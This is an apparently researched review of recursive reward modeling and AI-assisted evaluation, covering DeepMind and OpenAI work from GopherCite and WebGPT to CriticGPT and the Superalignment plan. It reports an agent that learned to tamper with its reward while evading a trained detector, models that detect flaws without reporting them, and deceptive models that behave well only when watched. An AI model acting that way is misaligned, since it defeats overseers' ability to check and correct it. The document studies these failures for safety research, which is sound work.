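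The tampering detector is the more instructive result for recursive reward modeling. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering and penalized the agent whenever the network detected it. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to spin between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. An assistant that points out flaws is also a kind of detector, so training an agent against a fixed assistant gives it the same incentive to find flaws the assistant misses.

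Uesato and colleagues mention amplification and debate as possible ways of helping supervisors give better approval, but they did not try either.

### Measuring a reward model without an agent

When an agent behaves badly, the reward model may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to learn from a good one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to tell these cases apart. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch it, but this can't distinguish them. It can also miss a bad reward model. If a user prefers A to B to C, but the model ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

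Their measure, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that can never change the best behavior, such as a constant added to every reward. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two functions over a broad sample of situations and actions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two reward functions that agree perfectly have distance 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, the reward lost by following the best policy for the learned function instead of the best policy for the true one. They also report that the distance predicted how well agents did after training.

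*STARC* (2023) later proved that EPIC gives no general guarantee about the share of the available reward that an agent might lose. EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward function, not on the gap in reward between the best and worst policies in the environment. A limit of 50 points is no help if that gap is only 10 points.

EPIC also needs a second reward function to compare a reward model with. Benchmarks have a true one, but the tasks for which Leike and colleagues proposed recursion do not. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data and trusting the larger groups of models that agree, but this would not expose an error that all the raters share.

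### Quotes and search results for raters

DeepMind's language-model projects helped people rate answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model that quotes sources to support its answers. Language models often make up facts, and a rater who does not know the subject cannot tell. A program checks that the quote matches the source word for word, and people judge whether it supports the answer. A reward model trained on their ratings greatly improved the answers, both when it picked the best of several candidates and when it supplied the reward for RL. The system can also decline to answer when the reward model's score is low.

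Sparrow, the dialogue model in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), extended this to conversation. Sparrow can write a Google search query, and the system adds the results to the conversation before Sparrow answers. The interface can show people the same results as evidence. The project also split good behavior into separate rules and asked raters about them one at a time, a small version of the hand-made breakdown Leike had described for computer chips.

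GopherCite comes closest to the recursive step. Its quotes help people evaluate its answers, and their ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train an agent. The 2018 proposal also allowed the agent and its assistant to share parameters. But GopherCite chooses the evidence for its own answers, so the help comes from the model being evaluated. A quote can match the source exactly and still mislead if the next paragraph, or a better source, contradicts it. The process also stops after one step, because GopherCite is not then used to help people judge another agent on a harder task.

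### No recursive experiment, and a change of laboratory

None of these five projects used an agent trained at one step to help people train the next. This is only weak evidence that DeepMind never tried, because five projects are a small part of its output and laboratories do not always publish pilot studies, especially unsuccessful ones. Leike's 2019 statement is better evidence, because he led the team that would have done the work, but it covers only the first year. In 2023 he guessed that so little had appeared on debate and related methods because researchers had not been very interested in more toy tasks or experiments with people alone, and because language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

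Jan Leike had left DeepMind by the time GopherCite and Sparrow came out. He spent four years there working on human feedback and recursive reward modeling before he joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The careers organization 80,000 Hours reports that he became head of alignment at OpenAI that year. Gleave and colleagues' paper already lists him at OpenAI, with a note that he did part of the work at DeepMind.

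### Hubinger's assessment

The most systematic outside review of recursive reward modeling came before the move. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organization, assessed each proposal against four questions. He modified the 2018 version by adding a check in which a person, helped by the current model, estimates the chance that the new model would do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down. Leike and colleagues had mentioned this kind of oversight as an option.

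**Outer alignment** is the question of whether people would be happy with a model that actually pursued its training objective. Hubinger considered what perfect training would produce. If models learn by imitating people who get help from earlier models, the ideal result behaves like a huge tree of people consulting one another. With recursive reward modeling, the people in the tree consult models that seek the highest possible reward, and it is hard to predict what such models would tell them. Hubinger considered it very much an open question whether this tree is aligned.

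**Inner alignment** is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective, rather than one with another goal that behaves well while people are watching. Hubinger relies mostly on his added check to address this. One way to rule out deception is to verify that a model cares only about the current step, because a model with no interest in the future has little reason to deceive anyone now. Recursive reward modeling often rewards long-term results, so this test may not be available, but it might still be possible to verify the weaker condition that the model cares only about the current episode.

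Uesato and colleagues' results, published six months later, somewhat support this concern. Agents that maximized approval one step at a time tampered in 18% to 26% of episodes even without decoupling, compared with 78% for ordinary RL, which lets an agent set up future chances to tamper. Leike had not claimed that recursive reward modeling would settle the matter. He told the Future of Life Institute that models that develop goals of their own were an open question, and that a demonstration of how such models could arise unexpectedly in training would be valuable.

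**Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Recursive reward modeling needs no demonstrations, but it has to train one general model on a wide range of poorly defined tasks, and Hubinger left open how efficiently it could do so. **Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system would be good enough for the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He saw an advantage here because the models can find ideas that no person would have had and can carry out long-term strategies, though he thought both abilities could also be dangerous. If the models in the tree have different goals for the final result, they might compete for control of it, which would make the system less useful and less safe.

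Hubinger's assessment is an argument about idealized systems and contains no experiments. It leaves open whether the method is safe, and it shows why good results on ordinary tasks would not settle that question.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Research on debate produced a more specific criticism. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already strengthened debate by letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its story. In 2020 they described the obfuscated arguments problem, which this change did not solve. A dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks reasonable, and the honest debater can know the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake.

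Suppose an agent claims a new footbridge is safe and supports this with a 1,000-step calculation. One step is wrong, and the bridge will collapse. A second agent has learned from thousands of designs that bridges like this one fail, but it cannot explain how it knows or say which step is wrong. An engineer has time to check one step. The second agent has to guess, and 999 times out of 1,000 it picks a correct step. The engineer then has a detailed argument and a failed objection, and approves the bridge.

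Dividing the argument does not help. If the agents split it into ten parts, split one of those into ten, and then do so once more, the objecting agent has to guess correctly three times at one-in-ten odds, so its chance is still 1 in 1,000. Questioning the first agent may not help either, because it may not know where the mistake is. The engineer could refuse to trust any long argument, but a correct calculation for a safe bridge looks the same. Even if each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%.

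The same problem affects recursive reward modeling whenever the assistant's job is to find objections, because even an assistant as capable as the planner may miss the decisive objection. The problem also weakens the 2018 paper's suggestion that users ask for an explanation along with a yes-or-no answer.

Leike and Christiano discussed the problem of obfuscated arguments online in 2023, when OpenAI announced a new alignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Leike did not understand why the problem had changed so many people's minds. He wrote that there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for some time on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research.

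Christiano agreed that debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little indication so far that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. He also observed that research on these methods had mostly dealt with more mundane difficulties, so few people had been in a position to encounter this one.

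The two men disagreed more over what people should evaluate. Christiano preferred that they judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out, which is close to the thinking behind decoupled approval. He understood Leike to see a larger role for judging results, as a manager judges an employee's work. Judging proposals can hold a system back, because it may know things about the consequences that its supervisors do not, while judging results gives a capable system a reason to seize control of whatever measures them.

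Leike most wanted to know whether a smart agent could slip a malicious piece of work, such as computer code, past a motivated person helped by a similarly smart AI trained for the purpose. He described this as a question of offense and defense.

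## OpenAI's experiments with AI-assisted evaluation, 2021 to 2024

At OpenAI, Leike had language models that could write material a rater might use, such as summaries, quotations and criticism. Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI researchers published four experiments in which a model's output helped people judge a model's work. The company later presented the first three as based on recursive reward modeling. A direct test would require a trained assistant, a reward model trained on assisted judgments, a comparison with unassisted training, and a further round. None of the four experiments met all these conditions, and they missed different ones.

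### Summarizing a book in layers

Judging a summary of a novel requires reading the novel first. People OpenAI paid to read and summarize books took more than 12 hours to read each one and over an hour to write its summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to train a summarizing model without anyone reading the books. Their models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could not read a whole book either, because they could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

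The method builds the summary in layers:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarizes the result.
3. The program joins the new summaries in the same way, up to eight at a time, until the model has written a single summary of the whole book.

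The average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and most books needed three levels above the passages. At every level, the model also received earlier summaries from that level so it could follow the story.

People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to provide data for ordinary reward modeling. One network wrote the summaries at every level. To judge a summary of summaries, people read the summaries it was based on instead of the book, and three comparisons took only 10 to 15 minutes.

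For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads, because the model could not have seen them in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries were still much better on average. Among the largest models, those trained with RL clearly beat those trained only to imitate people.

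### Dividing the evaluation or dividing the task

Wu and colleagues describe their method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the work. They say it is also recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher ones. The two descriptions lead to different conclusions about what the experiment tested.

In the 2018 proposal's example, one agent writes a novel and another summarizes the plot for the reader who judges it. The writing agent doesn't need that summary, whereas the model in the book project needed the lower summaries as its input. The person read the same short text as the model and then judged a short summary of it, which people can do unaided. The program had divided the work of summarizing rather than the work of judging, much as imitating an expert divides the question about pineapples in Denmark.

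The instructions to raters also support this reading. Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, even if that text was wrong about the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Under the instructions, a rater at the next level should approve a summary that repeats the mistake. Evaluation assistance should make such mistakes easier to notice, but here the lower-level summaries hid them.

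Wu and colleagues had considered a design closer to the 2018 proposal. The lower-level model would have helped the raters, who could have gone back to the book when the model's summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. The team found this design appealing and thought it might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They did not try it because their models could read only a little text at once, and it would have complicated both the software and the raters' job.

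Errors accumulated in the version Wu and colleagues built. Whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than summaries at any single level, and the researchers attribute this to mistakes added at each level. Raters also agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is some evidence that bad help leads to bad judgments, but it does not measure how fast errors grow along a chain of evaluators. The lower ratings reflect mistakes in both the summaries and the feedback, and no experiment separated the two.

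"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" did not compare its model with one trained on feedback from people who had read the books. The paper estimated that the time spent on 100,000 summaries and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books, and that a model would have had great difficulty learning from whole books anyway. A smaller comparison was feasible. The first summary of summaries covers 10 to 13 passages, and by the paper's own timing a person reads a passage in about two and a half minutes. Some raters could have read the original section in about half an hour, then judged the same pairs of summaries as raters who saw only the lower-level summaries. The difference between the two groups' choices would have shown how much not reading the original text affected the raters' judgments.

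Training at the upper levels gave discouraging results. A model trained only on the passages and the first level above them did about as well on whole books as a model trained at all levels, and the last large model trained at all levels was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested poor inputs at the upper levels and too little tuning as possible causes, but could not explain the decline or rule out a programming error.

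OpenAI's book summarization project met only some of the conditions for a direct test of recursive reward modeling. It trained a reward model on judgments that people made with access to lower-level summaries, then trained an agent by RL against that reward model. However, it used reward modeling to train the summarizer to summarize, not to help with evaluation. It had no agent trained on unassisted feedback for comparison, and it relied on readers for the final ratings because a novel has no single correct summary. The project repeated the process over several levels, but each level was the same kind of task and the extra levels brought no measurable gain.

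### Quotations from the model under evaluation

Three months later, OpenAI applied reward modeling to a question-answering system that could search the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only browser to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote from pages. When it stopped browsing, it received the question and its collected quotations and wrote an answer with references.

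WebGPT quoted its sources so that raters could check each claim against them. Otherwise, raters would have had to research each question independently, which Nakano and colleagues considered difficult and subjective. DeepMind's GopherCite used the same idea a few months later.

People first answered about 6,000 questions in the browser, and the model learned to imitate them. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its references. The researchers trained reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They tried using the reward model for RL and for rejection sampling, which requires no further training. In rejection sampling, the model writes up to 64 answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

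Rejection sampling worked better than RL. People preferred its answers to the imitating model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with RL. Adding RL to rejection sampling gave no significant benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left RL out of their main evaluations.

Judges preferred the best system's answers to those of the people who had used the browser in 56% of comparisons, and to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. They could see references only in the first comparison, because Reddit answers rarely have any and visible references would have revealed which answer came from the model. The two figures can't be used to measure how much references help a judge, since the competing answers were different. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with the browser users more meaningful, partly because facts are hard to check without references.

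OpenAI also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Web access, the human examples, or the raters' feedback could explain its advantage over GPT-3, and the test does not show how much the quotations contributed to that feedback.

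As with GopherCite, the model under evaluation also provided the help with evaluating its answers. The reward model gave one score to an answer together with its references, so a quotation helped the model if it made people prefer the answer, even if it made a wrong answer look well supported. An assistant trained to help raters would instead earn reward for accurate judgments, and it might look for evidence against the answer.

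Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and several pages repeat the myth that it does. The model can say yes and quote one of these pages. The quotation is real and supports the answer, so a rater who reads only that evidence may approve. OpenAI told raters to look for trustworthy sources, which removes some of these cases, but raters still saw only the sources the model had selected.

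WebGPT had no separately trained assistant. The researchers trained a reward model on judgments that raters made with the help of quotations, then trained an agent by RL against it. But none of the main evaluations compares the system with one whose raters saw no quotations, and the researchers did not use the finished model to help people judge another agent.

### A critic trained by imitation

Criticism is a more natural job for a separate assistant, because the critic and the answering model can be rewarded for different things. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws and measured whether people found more of them with its help. They chose a simple task so they could study it in detail. A model summarizes one aspect, such as the setting, of a short story, encyclopedia article or news article. One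 summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

Saunders and colleagues trained the critic with supervised learning on thousands of human-written critiques of answers. They list the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation, since it had improved similar models a good deal. People judged the critic's work only after this training, marking its critiques as helpful or not. The model learned to predict these marks, and its predictions determined the order in which raters saw the critiques.

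In the main experiment, people received a text, a topic and a summary, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find. The texts were up to 3,840 tokens long, and people read only as much as they needed. Half worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could accept, edit or ignore each one. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them.

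With AI-written critiques, people found about 50% more flaws in all three kinds of summaries, in about the same amount of time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

Raters who list more complaints are not necessarily judging better, because a persuasive critique can mislead them about a good summary. The deliberately flawed summaries provide a check, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong and later judged whether other people had found the hidden flaw and whether their further critiques were valid.

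| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per flawed summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model summaries in which people found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the extra criticism was about as accurate as what people wrote alone. This is the best evidence from the four experiments that a model can help people notice flaws they would have missed. However, people can judge these summaries unaided in about ten minutes, and they miss flaws mainly by not reading carefully. The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of workers, so in effect it reminded them to be as careful as they were at their best. The result is little evidence about whether a critic would help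 raters judge work they cannot understand.

A less prominent result from Saunders and colleagues matters more for reward modeling, because reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. The researchers first tested critiques on this task, using the combined opinion of five unaided people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people improved a single rater's choices by a statistically significant amount. Critiques from the model sped raters up, but the improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then switched to counting flaws because detecting an effect took less work, so their positive result concerns a different kind of feedback from the one most reward models use.

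Saunders and colleagues describe their experiment as a way to reduce the risk of a two-step version of recursive reward modeling before building it. If help improves people's labels, labels made with help should be a better training signal. They describe training a model on such labels as a next step, followed by critics that help people judge other critics. They did not train a reward model on assisted judgments, train an RL agent or repeat the process. Their critic also learned by imitation, whereas recursive reward modeling requires the assistant to be trained with reward modeling.

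### Flaws that a model detects but does not write down

Critiques help only with the flaws they mention, so Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model's critiques include every flaw the model can detect. They had trained the model both to write critiques and to predict whether an answer contained any flaw. If its predictions distinguish good answers from bad better than its critiques do, the model detects flaws that it does not mention.

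They compared the two abilities by using each to choose between answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For the detection score, the model predicts how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower prediction.
3. For the critique score, the model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.
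4. People rate the answers that each method kept.

The gap is the difference in quality between the summaries selected using the model's predictions and those people select using its critiques. Suppose one summary gets a character's motive wrong. The model predicts that this summary is probably flawed, but its critique mentions only a missing comma. Selecting by the prediction keeps the better summary, while people who rely on the critique may keep the worse one.

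On summaries, detection did better than critiques at every model size, and the gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues also tested four tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique. Detection did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. The size and direction of the gap seem to depend on the task.

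A positive gap can reflect more than what a model leaves out. The model could base its prediction on something other than the flaws, such as the writing style of a worker who often makes mistakes, and there would be no flaw for a critique to name. The measure also favors critiques over detection, because a model can guess at a problem it has little evidence for, and the person who checks the critique will throw out a bad guess. Finally, people rated the summaries in the last step, and the main experiment had shown that people miss flaws.

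Even so, the gap shows how recursive reward modeling could fail even when the assistant is as capable as the agent it checks. If a model's answers contain flaws that its critic does not explain, raters will not mark them down, and training will teach the model to produce answers that look good despite their flaws. In Barnes and Christiano's footbridge case, too, the second agent can tell that something is wrong but cannot show the engineer where.

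Critiques can also reveal flaws that human labels miss. If no programmer had discovered a common security weakness, people would label the vulnerable code as safe, and a model trained on their labels would learn nothing about the weakness. A critic might still describe it, and a programmer could then confirm it by checking the description.

Saunders and colleagues reported that people found fewer flaws in the answers of larger models, but that the models' ability to criticize their own answers improved faster with size. This was encouraging, but they had no strong reason to believe that the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would disappear if RL trained both the answers and the critiques, as in recursive reward modeling.

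OpenAI researchers also tested a simple form of debate, in which any critique that seems helpful counts against an answer without a person reviewing it. This method picked the honest summary over the misleading one less often than the model's direct prediction of flaws did, however many critiques the model wrote. The researchers concluded that debate needs a reliable way to score critiques automatically, whereas recursive reward modeling can begin with weaker critiques because a person reads several of them and decides which matter.

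### A critic trained with human feedback

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used reward modeling to train OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. They chose code partly because OpenAI's alignment plans relied on AI systems that would do research, much of which is programming, and partly because people can agree more easily on whether a bug is real than on whether a conversation went well.

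The main difficulty was judging the critic, because a rater who cannot find a bug also cannot tell whether a critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described what was wrong as if they had caught it in a review, then compared three model-written critiques with that description, so they could see at once which critiques had found the planted bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used RL to train the critic against it.

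This method depends on flaws being easier to plant than to find, which seems plausible for code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters often disagreed about critiques when they had not been told where the bug was, so the reward model learned from poorer data. On a task that people cannot judge, researchers would have to plant flaws without understanding the work well enough to know whether those flaws were realistic.

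The contractors could test each planted bug against an existing critic, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI updated this critic twice, so an early CriticGPT helped produce training data for a later one. This resembles recursion, but the earlier critic helped contractors select harder bugs and did not help anyone evaluate the later critic's comments.

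Critics can find more problems simply by complaining more. To control this, the researchers added a search to the finished model. It forces the critic to quote part of the code and comment on it, repeats this in several rounds, and keeps the most promising versions. Of the 28 critiques it produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a bonus per passage. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two comments and another scores 0.6 with four. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.8, and the longer one wins. A larger bonus finds more real bugs and brings in more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training another model.

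### Real bugs and invented ones

Contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT served as the human benchmark. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser degree because they did not know particular Python libraries or because the bugs were hard. They roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to match CriticGPT, even when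 CriticGPT ran without the search.

The second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's at the same rate. Although these bugs occurred naturally, they favor human reviewers more than the planted bugs do, because a person had to notice each one for it to enter the set. The test therefore cannot measure how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook.

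In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT over a large sample of ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater was as harsh only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, while the 6% covers supposedly flawless answers in general. The experiment still shows that the critic could direct people to errors in real training data.

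CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still quite high. In one of their samples, a function should open files only from a folder called "safedir". The code checked only whether the path began with that name, so it would also accept a folder with a longer name starting the same way. The critic caught this serious error, but it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which was not a problem in the task as given.

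Contractors who received a critique that CriticGPT had already filled in were good at removing some of this noise. They often deleted comments and occasionally added their own. These teams wrote much more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than the model's own. They invented fewer problems than the model alone, though more than unaided people. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the team's critiques to an unaided person's 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, a difference within the margin of error.

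As in the 2022 study, the results were worse when people had to choose between two answers. The researchers collected hard problems from programming competitions and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution. They could read a critique of each but could not run the code. An early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computing time, because it wrote only one critique of each solution, while they had to generate many solutions to get a convincing wrong one.

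This was the only part of the project that used problems with known answers to directly measure whether help improves the choices used to train a reward model. The failure may be specific to an early critic and very difficult problems. But neither of OpenAI's critique projects showed that a model's critiques helped people choose the better of two answers more often.

The project also made it harder to interpret the gap that Saunders and colleagues had measured. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no predictions therefore do not show everything it can detect. McAleese and colleagues left the question of what critics omit to later work.

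### A successor trained with the critic's help

Raters are given help so that their feedback will train better models. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal evaluation would train one code-writing model on feedback from raters with a critic and another on feedback from raters without one, then compare the two models. They did not run this experiment because it was too expensive, and instead assumed that labels from people who catch more bugs would produce a better model.

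They argued that the assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases and add others, and consistent errors do more damage in training than random ones. Random mistakes by different raters partly cancel out, but if a critic always makes the same complaint, raters who accept it will all mark down the same harmless behavior. In the file-opening example, a successor might learn to avoid opening files for reading only, or to add options nobody asked for, because the reward model would treat this as something people want.

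The CriticGPT paper reports no model trained on critic-assisted labels. OpenAI may have used CriticGPT to label data for a later product without reporting it, since companies rarely publish the details of such training. Even if it did, researchers would still need a matching model trained without the critic to know whether the help had made a difference.

McAleese and colleagues call critiques only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and say they do not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critiques can support one effectively. CriticGPT was nevertheless the first OpenAI assistant trained through reward modeling specifically to help with evaluation. The book project had gone furthest with the other half of the procedure, in which feedback from one level trains the next, but OpenAI's published experiments never combined the two halves.

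| Experiment | Assistant trained with reward modeling to help people evaluate | Assisted judgments train a reward model | RL agent compared with one trained on unassisted feedback, using known answers | Step repeated on a harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries (Wu and colleagues) | In part: reward modeling trained it to summarize, not to help evaluate | Yes, if the lower summaries count as help | RL, but no unassisted comparison or known answers | In part: several levels of the same task, with no gain from the upper ones |
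| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | No: the answering model chose its own quotations | Yes, if those quotations count as help | RL, but no such comparison in the main evaluations | No |
| Self-critiquing models (Saunders and colleagues) | No: the critic learned by imitation | No | No | No |
| CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | Yes | None reported | None reported | No |

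## Recursive reward modeling in OpenAI's plans, 2022 to 2024

While its researchers worked on these experiments, OpenAI published plans for supervising much more capable systems. Leike had taken over its alignment team from Christiano, who left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, as he recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In 2022 Leike began a series of blog posts on the approach that excited him most. The first post argued for recursive reward modeling as a way to extend RLHF to tasks that are hard to evaluate.

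### The August 2022 plan

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made the idea central to the company's alignment work. The company planned to train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate AI, and finally train them to do alignment research.

Human feedback worked well for OpenAI's products. People preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The RLHF training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Leike, Schulman and Wu still did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as smart as any person. They expected models to take on jobs that people can't judge accurately, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase.

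They named recursive reward modeling (RRM), debate and iterated amplification as ways around this, and wrote, "Currently our main direction is based on RRM." Their examples were the book summaries, WebGPT, the self-critiquing models, and a set of coding tasks, still in preparation, that people could not reliably evaluate without help.

The plan describes the method as training models to help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge directly. This description includes the assistance but not the recursion, so any useful summary, quotation or critique counts as progress. At least one outside reader still understood the term in its original sense. *Notes on OpenAI's alignment plan* describes models that help people judge a philosophy essay, and further models that help people judge those models.

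Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment solution that would keep working at every level of capability, and they thought finding one would be very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, while researchers increasingly spent their time reviewing its work. Recursive reward modeling therefore didn't have to scale as far as in the 2018 proposal. It only had to be good enough to supervise alignment research, and the resulting systems would help find the methods to use after it.

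The plan also lists ways it might fail:

- AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases and inconsistencies in the assistant.
- Lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over if AI develops in sudden jumps.
- The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal.
- The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

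Leike, Schulman and Wu added that OpenAI was investing too little in robustness and in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Amplified bias is the danger most specific to recursive reward modeling. It is a version of the 2018 question of whether errors grow along the chain, and the plan cites no measurement of it.

### The Superalignment announcement

In July 2023 OpenAI raised the target from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to then run this system on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

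OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. It acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. It defined a solution as including evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers.

In the announcement, OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, which it called scalable oversight, but it did not mention recursive reward modeling, debate or amplification. The team would also study generalization, or how models extend people's oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise. It would search automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

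OpenAI had not dropped the idea, even though it left out the name. When a reader asked on the Alignment Forum whether debate, recursive reward modeling and amplification would be the team's main approach, Leike answered that it planned to keep pursuing them. He told AXRP the same month that recursive reward modeling was one typical example of scalable oversight, and that his team wanted to try all of these techniques and compare them. In eleven months, recursive reward modeling had gone from the basis of OpenAI's main direction to one of several candidates.

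### What the team had still to try

Leike told AXRP that a critique model was the simplest kind of assistant and the next step up from RLHF. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if an assistant learned to write criticisms that only sounded right. People who relied on it would get better at noticing what sounds wrong, and they would train the next assistant accordingly. Successive assistants could end up producing ever more convincing criticism of the wrong things.

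Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to figure out about scalable oversight. He said it was why he was excited to implement and test the techniques. One test would be to deliberately train a deceptive model and measure how much effort it took to get it past the oversight. Nearly five years after the 2018 paper, no experiment had yet tested whether errors spread along the chain.

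In preliminary tests at OpenAI, people who could not program used AI help to look for problems in code. Leike said they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". He concluded that people need some knowledge of a subject for AI help to be useful, which limits how much it can help them with tasks beyond their own expertise.

Asked in the forum thread why interest in debate and amplification seemed to have faded outside OpenAI, Leike said that language models were too weak for much beyond critiques, and that OpenAI had tried "a little bit" in the early days of GPT-4. He did not describe what OpenAI had tried, so the remark is not evidence that a recursive experiment failed. It fits what he told AXRP about automating alignment research, which was that the team had made many attempts with GPT-4 and found it not smart enough to be very useful.

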